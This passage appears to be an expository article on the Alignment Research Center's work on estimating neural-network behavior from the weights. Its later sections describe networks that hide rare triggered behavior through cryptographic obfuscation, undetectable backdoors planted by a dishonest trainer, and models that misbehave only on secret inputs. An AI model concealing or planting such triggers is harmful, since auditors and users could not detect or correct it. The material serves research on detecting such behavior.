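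ARC also associates being mechanistic with breaking a network into simple parts that cannot "conspire". A single neuron is too simple to be deceptive, but many neurons together could be. Many of ARC's estimators therefore sum terms that, as far as anyone can tell in advance, are uncorrelated.

One objection is that the conjecture cannot be refuted, because one of its conditions is undefined. If a mechanistic estimator does worse than sampling on some network, ARC holds that the explanation must have left out some of the structure. ARC can also reject an estimator that always matches sampling by saying it is not mechanistic. Hilton partly concedes the objection, reporting that ARC's researchers can confidently classify most estimators but cannot yet state the definition in a form that anyone else can check.

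In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director nevertheless calls its research program a "specific and falsifiable technical bet", and thinks there is a significant probability that a failure would become clear within 6 to 12 months. The bet is that ARC can find useful explanations for neural networks, and it can fail in practice even if nobody ever defines "mechanistic".

A stricter performance requirement can partly replace a definition of "mechanistic". ARC's stronger conjecture required a logarithmic gain that sampling with well-chosen inputs does not achieve in general. The conjecture therefore makes a substantive claim even without the word "mechanistic", and the counterexample described earlier could refute it.

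### Explanations that an estimator can check

Another way to make the principle precise would be to require the estimator to check its explanation. The standard model for this is a Merlin–Arthur protocol. Merlin, who has unlimited computing power but may lie, sends a proof. Arthur, who has limited time and can flip coins, checks it. Every true claim must have a proof that Arthur accepts, and he must reject any proof of a false claim with high probability.

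In 2016, Williams gave a protocol of this kind that counts the satisfying assignments of a CNF formula with n variables in about 2^(n/2) steps. It splits the variables into two halves, as in the pair-counting problem described earlier. For the formula "x or y", each half is one variable. Merlin sends a polynomial T and claims that T(y) is the number of values of x that satisfy the formula for a given y. The correct polynomial is T(y) = 1 + y, so the total count is T(0) + T(1) = 3.

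Suppose Merlin sends the constant polynomial 2 instead, to support a false count of 4. Arthur writes the formula as 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y) and picks a random y modulo 101, say 37. The formula gives 37 for x = 0 and 1 for x = 1, for a total of 38. Merlin's polynomial gives 2, so Arthur rejects. The polynomials 1 + y and 2 agree only at y = 1, so Arthur misses the lie with probability 1/101.

Arthur also generalizes from a single random point, but he knows that he can do so because two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a few points. His check therefore seems to pass Hilton's test for deductive reasoning.

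In general, Arthur adds up about 2^(n/2) terms, and Merlin's polynomial has at least about 2^(n/2) coefficients. For 100 variables, that is about 10¹⁵ numbers, while the matching sampling principle allows an explanation only about as long as the formula. In return for the long proof, Arthur gets an exact count that he doesn't have to take on trust. With about the same number of steps, the principle promises only an error of order 2^(−n/4), or about 3 × 10⁻⁸ for 100 variables. (The protocol refuted a Merlin–Arthur version of SETH ten years before the October 2026 algorithms refuted SETH itself.)

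Exact counts of satisfying assignments probably don't always have short proofs. A proof that the count is zero is a proof that the formula is unsatisfiable, and if Arthur, the randomized verifier, could quickly check such a proof for every unsatisfiable formula, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse.

ARC has a related conjecture, the computational no-coincidence principle, that does specify what a verifier has to do. It concerns reversible circuits, whose 3n-bit input can be recovered from their 3n-bit output. Some of these circuits have the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. For a random function, about 2ⁿ inputs ending in n zeros would produce such an output, so a circuit with none would be an extraordinary coincidence. According to the conjecture, some polynomial-time verifier accepts every circuit with this property when given a suitable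 short string, but for at least 99 percent of random circuits, no string makes it accept.

Hilton explains that the 1 percent matters because a verifier that had to reject every circuit without the property would require NP = coNP, which ARC doesn't believe. The conjecture requires only a verifier that detects some structure that could cause the coincidence. This version is precise enough to be false, but a disproof would be hard to find. Provided that random circuits rarely have the property, as Hilton expects, a disproof would also show that P ≠ NP, because if P equaled NP, a fast algorithm could test for the property directly.

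For the matching sampling principle itself, ARC accepts explanations that the estimator can't check. ARC's main goal is a version of the principle in which a second algorithm builds the explanation while the network trains. That version already guarantees accuracy on average over the randomness of training, even if the estimator can't check the explanation.

ARC's other reason is that some true explanations have no short proof. Suppose the training algorithm tries many weight settings and keeps one that, by chance, gives the network an unusual average output. An algorithm with a record of the search can report this, but it can't give a short proof of it.

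In the extreme case, every weight setting gives a completely random function, and someone picks the one whose average output is furthest from 1/2. With 40 input bits and a million bits of weights, that average is about 0.0006 away from 1/2, more than a thousand times the typical distance. Sampling detects the difference after about 800,000 runs. An estimator given only the fact that the function is random would predict that half of the unseen inputs give 1. To match the accuracy of four million samples, it would have to run the network on more than half of the trillion possible inputs. An explanation that reports the unusual average solves the problem, but the estimate then depends on the report being correct.

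For a version with verifiable explanations, ARC would allow |θ| times as much running time, which is enough to run every input in this example. ARC dislikes this version partly because it expects the extra running time to be impractical for real networks. Without the word "mechanistic", this version would also follow from Adleman's argument. That argument needs no explanation of the network, because a fixed list of about |θ|/ε² inputs gives accurate estimates for every θ.

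Explanations are harder to search for if they can't be verified. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* points out that a formal verifier would turn finding explanations into a search problem with an objective that is easy to compute.

### Programs and compression

Suppose M is a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. Then θ can be any program, and ARC cuts off its run after a million steps. The principle then requires a single estimator that can handle every program, given an explanation about as long as the program. ARC argues that solving this case would solve all the others, because one can write any network as a program only a constant amount longer than that network's θ.

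If the program is the context instead, the estimator gets no explanation and has to match sampling on average over random programs. Every program has some chance of being drawn, so the estimate must approach the truth for every program as ε shrinks, but this can take very long. For example, the chance of drawing one particular 40-bit program is 2⁻⁴⁰. If its outputs are 0 or 1, the average guarantee ensures an error of at most 0.01 only once the estimator has time for about 3 × 10¹⁵ runs, whereas sampling needs 2,500. ARC expects that such an estimator would have to search systematically for structure, since it has no explanation to identify it.

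One possible approach uses compressed programs as explanations. ARC calls θ efficiently compressible if a much shorter program can reconstruct it in time proportional to |θ|. The plan has two steps:

1. Find an estimator that needs no explanation and works for every θ that is not efficiently compressible.
2. For any other θ, supply a compressed version as the explanation. The estimator checks that it unpacks to θ, then applies the first estimator to the compressed version.

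The hope is that any structure that makes an average-case estimator fail also makes the network compressible. A counting argument supports part of this. If the estimator fails on at most one in 2ᵏ weight settings, each failure can be numbered using about |θ| − k bits, so it has a description about k bits shorter than the weights themselves. But recovering the weights from that number might require going through all 2^|θ| settings, and the plan needs a description that can be decoded quickly.

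The unlucky random function is an example of this gap. "The setting whose average is furthest from 1/2" is a very short description, but presumably no fast program can find the setting from it. The first estimator would then have to handle this network without an explanation, and it would do worse than sampling. With many more than |θ| contexts, the problem mostly disappears, because no setting can be that unlucky on average over all of them.

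AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself, shows the same tradeoff between short and fast descriptions. The rules of the games, the training algorithm and a random seed determine all its weights, but computing the weights from them requires repeating the whole training run. ARC tentatively proposes using a series of programs as the explanation, each longer than the last but faster to run. ARC has not yet fully worked out any nontrivial example.

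## Could a trained network hide its behavior from an estimator that reads its weights?

The theorems cover networks with random weights and networks whose weights are chosen to make estimation hard, as in the proofs of #P-hardness. Ordinary trained networks fit neither case, because training adjusts their weights many times, but developers don't choose them to make estimation hard. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious developer could build a network that conceals some rare behavior from every efficient algorithm, even one that reads all the weights. Nobody has shown that ordinary training produces such networks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to handle concealed behavior, whether it comes from a malicious developer or from ordinary training, by building an explanation of the network's behavior while the network trains.

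### Secrets in the weights

A pseudorandom function combines an input with a secret key and returns a bit. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish its outputs from coin flips. Such a function doesn't hide a network's average from an estimator that reads the weights, because the network has to contain the key and the estimator can read it. The average is very close to 1/2 in any case, since otherwise the outputs would not resemble coin flips. A threshold that changed the average to, say, 0.51 would be one of the network's constants, as in the polynomial network described earlier.

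*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives the similar example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a particular 256-bit hash is infeasible, but it is easy to estimate that hash's probability as 2⁻²⁵⁶ by treating the function as random.

A network can hide an input that triggers a particular output if its weights contain only a scrambled version of that input. Let G be a cryptographic pseudorandom generator that stretches 128 bits to 256, and let a network output 1 when G(x) equals a stored string y. If the developer picked a secret s and stored y = G(s), the network outputs 1 on s, so its average is at least 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. If y were a random 256-bit string instead, some x would match it with probability at most 2⁻¹²⁸, so the average would almost certainly be 0. No efficient algorithm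 can tell the two kinds of y apart, so none can reliably estimate the average to within a percentage of its true value. If such generators exist, relative error is therefore hard to guarantee even for networks that a simple program can generate.

Anyone who reads these weights can still see that the network compares something with y. Obfuscation would hide this comparison by rewriting the network so that it computes the same function but is hard to analyze. If two programs of the same size compute the same function, no efficient algorithm can tell which of them an indistinguishability obfuscator has rewritten. When y is random, the network above almost certainly outputs 0 on every input, so its obfuscated form looks like that of a network built only to output 0. Since no efficient algorithm can tell a random y from G(s), the obfuscated network with a working trigger looks the same too.

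Known constructions of such obfuscators rely on unproven assumptions, such as that linear equations with random errors are hard to solve. ARC reports that most cryptographers believe such obfuscators exist. It also says that obfuscated code reveals nothing beyond the program's input-output behavior, which is a stronger property than these obfuscators guarantee. Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no obfuscator can provide that property for every program.

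Plain sampling still works on an obfuscated network, because its guarantee holds for every network. Obfuscation can only prevent an estimator from doing much better than sampling, above all on rare events. It also gives no precise bounds for common events, because cryptographic guarantees usually separate only polynomial time from longer times. They don't show, for example, that detecting a bias of 0.001 takes a million passes rather than 30,000.

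### Undetectable backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed how to plant a backdoor in a network so that it still looks just like an honestly trained one, whereas obfuscated code would look unusual. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few bits, such as the last digits of the requested amount.

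| Type of classifier | What the inspector can use | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Outputs only | Nobody can forge digital signatures |
| Random Fourier features (fixed random waves of the input, with a trained output layer) | Weights and training data | Certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case |
| One hidden layer of random ReLU neurons | Weights and training data | Finding a planted clique, a fully connected group hidden in a random graph, is hard |

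In the first construction, the classifier changes its answer if part of the input is a valid digital signature. Reading the weights may expose the signature check, but nobody can produce a valid signature without the company's private key. The other two backdoors stay hidden even from someone who reads the weights. To plant them, the company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers.

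These backdoors barely affect the average output on ordinary inputs, since a noticeable change would make them detectable. But they greatly affect whether a slight alteration to an input can change the output. Suppose an ideal training algorithm produced classifiers whose answers never changed when the input was altered slightly. With an undetectable backdoor for that algorithm, every input would have a slight alteration that changed the answer. The share of inputs with such an alteration would be 0 for the clean classifier and 1 for the backdoored one, yet any efficient estimator would have to return nearly the same value for both, or it would detect the backdoor. Sampling doesn't help, because checking even one input means searching all its neighbors.

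Goldwasser and colleagues considered several defenses that don't require detecting the backdoor. The bank could supply the random numbers, but it would still need proof that the company used them, and producing that proof takes considerably more work than training. A few extra training steps may not help, since the signature-based backdoor can survive them. Adding noise to each input works only if the bank knows roughly how large the company's alterations are.

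### Building the explanation during training

ARC's reply to obfuscation is that an observer of the training process can record facts that would be infeasible to extract from the finished network. The Alignment Research Center has a "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle based on this idea. A training algorithm T turns a random seed into weights, and an explaining algorithm E turns the same seed into an explanation. There are three main conditions:

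- For every T there must be a suitable E that takes at most a constant times as long to run.
- With the explanation, a mechanistic estimator must match the cost and accuracy of sampling.
- The accuracy is an average over random seeds and contexts, so the estimator may do badly on a few training runs.

If E took as long as T, this would double the cost of training, which ARC considers a small price for avoiding catastrophe.

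The network with the stored string y shows how this could work. If T draws s at random, computes y = G(s) and then discards s, E can write s into the explanation. The estimator can then confirm that s is a trigger by running G once, although finding s from y alone would be infeasible.

ARC has partly worked out one example with trained weights, the network described earlier with a very wide random hidden layer. The explanation for this network consists of a polynomial's coefficients, which ARC believes E can learn in parallel with gradient descent, the standard training method. If the hidden layer is vastly wider than the input, the estimator can do the remaining calculation quickly enough by brute force. For more moderate widths, ARC was still looking for a faster method in 2025.

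A possible counterexample, which isn't from a published source, is a network that computes a one-way function of its own weights and runs the result as a program on the input. Every training step replaces this program with an unrelated one, so E's notes on earlier steps are useless, and E has to explain the final program from scratch. If the function's values look random, the final program resembles a random one, and an estimator that handles random programs without an explanation should handle this network too. ARC conjectures that such an estimator exists but hasn't found one. If none exists, the principle could fail here, unless E has enough time to analyze the final program.

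Secrets from outside the seed cause a different problem. The second and third backdoors above stay undetectable even after the company reveals the random numbers it used, so those numbers don't help an explainer find the backdoor. The explainer would also need as input how the company generated them. The formal principle avoids this problem because it lets the explainer E depend on the training algorithm T. If someone built a secret into T, there is an E with the same secret built in, but an auditor has no way to find that E.

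One of ARC's proposals is to use a compressed description of the weights as the explanation, but ARC says it is unclear whether an explainer could find that description as fast as training finds the weights.

### Does surprising behavior always have a reason?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s belief that explanations exist comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics happens for a reason. For example, if 11 percent of the digits of π were 3s, we would expect someone to find out why. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this principle into the conjecture about reversible circuits described earlier. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. Under the conjecture, some fast verifier accepts every circuit with this property when given a suitable short string, but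 rejects 99 percent of random circuits whatever the string.

If a circuit behaved like a random function, the chance of it having this property would be about e^(−2ⁿ), or 10⁻⁴⁴⁵ for n = 10. Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has it because it turns final zeros into ones.

ARC first considered a simpler coincidence, a circuit that outputs 1 on every input. That version was too easy, because a verifier could run the circuit on a few random inputs and accept if every output was 1. Sampling doesn't help with the final version, since finding even one input that breaks the property may be infeasible.

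Obfuscation does not refute the conjecture. If someone obfuscates a circuit that has the property for a simple reason, the short string can contain the original circuit, the reason, and the obfuscator's random bits. The verifier reruns the obfuscation and checks that the result matches. But the conjecture requires only that this string exists, and someone who has only the obfuscated circuit may be unable to find it.

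One objection is that some coincidences happen by chance. Hilton agrees and proposes counting the alternatives. Ten bits can specify about a thousand possibilities, so if each has a 1 percent chance, around ten should occur by chance. The principle applies only when coincidences are much more common than this.

Another concern is how few mistakes the verifier may make. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, under an extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. These versions can plausibly be only so strong, because there are only exponentially many circuits of a given size. A fast verifier with a small enough error rate would therefore make no mistakes at all, which would require NP = coNP.

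To apply the principle to neural networks, we need random networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) showed in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* that wide, deep networks have this property exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages 0 over standard Gaussian inputs. The result relies on an approximation that ignores small effects of finite width.

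ReLU fails this test. For two inputs at right angles, the correlation between a neuron's values on them, taken over random weights, rises from 0 to 0.32 after one ReLU layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and approaches 1 in very deep networks. Subtracting 1/√(2π) from ReLU makes its average 0, and a correlation of 0.5 then falls to 0.43 after one layer, 0.36 after two, and eventually to 0. Tanh already has an average of 0.

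Dunbar and Aaronson therefore state a version of the conjecture for tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs, and take no position on whether it is true. The coincidence is that none of the 2ⁿ inputs made of 1s and −1s gives an output whose n values are all negative. This version needs a repair because the coincidence is too common. If the outputs behave independently, each input has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving such an output, so about 37 percent of random networks have the property. No verifier can accept all of these and also reject 99 percent of random networks. Requiring only half of the output values to be negative would make the coincidence rare.

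### Rare outputs of small transformers

Wu and Hilton ran the tests on small transformers mentioned earlier, which estimated how often a model ranks a given rare token highest. (This is Gabriel Wu, not the lead author of the work on random MLPs.) The inputs consisted of independently drawn random tokens from eight distributions, including hexadecimal characters, Spanish text and fragments of Python code. For each model and distribution, they chose 256 target tokens, whose true probabilities they measured with 4.3 billion runs. Each estimator could use about as much computation as 65,536 passes. They compared four methods:

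- **Independent token gradients.** This version of importance sampling uses gradients to find tokens that favor the target, then draws each position separately with those tokens more likely.
- **Metropolis–Hastings.** This version takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter only together.
- **Quadratic logit decomposition.** This method splits the activations just before the output into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. Pairing every first part with every second part turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones.
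- **Gaussian logit difference.** This baseline treats the gap between the target's score and the highest score as Gaussian.

The two versions of importance sampling performed best, followed by the quadratic method. The Gaussian baseline was barely better than always giving the same answer. The version of importance sampling that uses independent gradients did better on smaller models, and the version that uses Metropolis–Hastings did better on larger ones, perhaps because larger models depend more on combinations of tokens.

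The ranking depends on the loss used to score the estimates. Wu and Hilton's loss penalizes an estimate that is ten times too low almost five times as much as one that is ten times too high, and is infinite for an estimate of 0. To avoid infinite losses, they first adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that nobody would know those probabilities in practice. They scored the unadjusted estimates on the same models and distributions, using a loss that stays finite at 0. Importance sampling often found no input that produced the rarest tokens, so it returned 0.

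They also introduced a method that splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with a population of activations, keeps those that come closest to producing the target output, replaces the rest with altered copies of those it kept, and repeats. Keeping half in each of thirty rounds would reach an event with a probability of about one in a billion. When the loss penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the quadratic method on the two-layer model. When the loss penalized underestimates heavily, the quadratic method did better because its errors are usually overestimates.

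The new method draws activations from a fitted distribution, and some of them may not correspond to any text. The benchmark is also imprecise for the rarest tokens. An event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so the benchmark's estimate of its probability has a typical error of nearly 50 percent.

These experiments show that estimators can beat plain sampling on rare outputs of ordinary trained models. They don't test hidden behavior, because nobody trained the models to conceal anything. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* points out that single tokens are also an unrealistic target, since a filter could block a dangerous one. Harmful behavior more often involves long outputs. For that problem, Parulekar and Liu cite a 2026 method by Angell and colleagues that steers a model toward unsafe answers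 and corrects for the steering. It needs far fewer samples than plain sampling to estimate how often a given prompt leads to a harmful answer.

### Networks with 10 to 432 weights

A trained network's behavior can be hard to estimate from its weights even if nobody designed it to be. *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), contains networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks. In the task ARC studied most, a recurrent network reads a list of numbers and has to give the position of the second largest. The aim is to estimate the network's accuracy on Gaussian inputs.

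The smallest of the three networks that ARC analyzed reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, and has 10 weights. An ideal version would compute ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁) and choose a position based on which one is positive. In the trained network, the coefficients of x₀ and x₁ differ by about one part in 2,048 for some inputs, so it gives the wrong answer when the two numbers are almost equal. The geometry of this narrow region of inputs gives an error rate of about one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. This calculation takes a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of passes for similar precision.

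| Weights | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | ARC's mechanistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Almost 100% | Much more efficient than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly matches sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Does not match sampling |

For the 10-weight network, ARC checked each region in which the output is a linear function of the inputs. The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list. Approximate symmetries made the 32-weight network manageable, but this approach was not feasible for the one with 432 weights. ARC identified what some of that network's 16 neurons do. For example, one approximately stores the largest number seen before the most recent one, or 0 if those earlier numbers are all negative. But 11 neurons have mostly dense connections that ARC couldn't explain, and the small errors in its approximations add up. ARC has set an open challenge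 to match sampling on this network, and said that success on most of the larger AlgZoo models would be a major breakthrough.

This example involves no cryptography, and its network is tiny. But the network applies the same weights at every step, and such reuse also puts random recurrent networks outside the scope of the existing theorems.

### Inputs that no formula describes

The theorems about random networks assume Gaussian inputs, but no formula describes the messages that people send to a chatbot. One answer from ARC is to put a generative model in front of the network. For example, one could treat a picture generator and a classifier of animal pictures as a single network whose input is random noise. How well the estimate applies to real pictures then depends on how realistic the generated ones are.

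The Alignment Research Center also proposes to learn the input distribution from samples and analyze only the network mechanistically. Suppose the inputs are single numbers from a Gaussian with a variance of 1 and an unknown mean, which happens to be 0, and the network outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3. Estimating the probability of a 1 by counting how often it occurs in 10,000 samples gives a typical relative error of 27 percent. Estimating the mean from the same samples and calculating the probability from it reduces the error to about 3 percent. This improvement depends on knowing the distribution is Gaussian. If the tail had a different shape, the calculation could be badly wrong, and the samples might not show it.

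Learning from samples in this way seems to conflict with ARC's rule against assuming that unseen cases resemble seen ones. ARC responds that training may have optimized a network to look safe, but nothing has optimized nature to deceive us. ARC makes an exception for poisoned data, and says it has spent very little time on these problems.

Even a perfect estimate applies only to the input distribution it was computed for. A trigger may be almost impossible under the test distribution and still appear in deployment because someone sends it deliberately. Wu and Hilton suggest a test distribution wide enough to give every possible deployment input some probability, however small. ARC would also search for distributions that make catastrophe likely, including ones that nobody can sample from. Its example is a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a number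 published as a factoring challenge. ARC wants to be able to train this behavior away without knowing the factors. Importance sampling would require finding the factors first, so an estimator would have to work from the weights.
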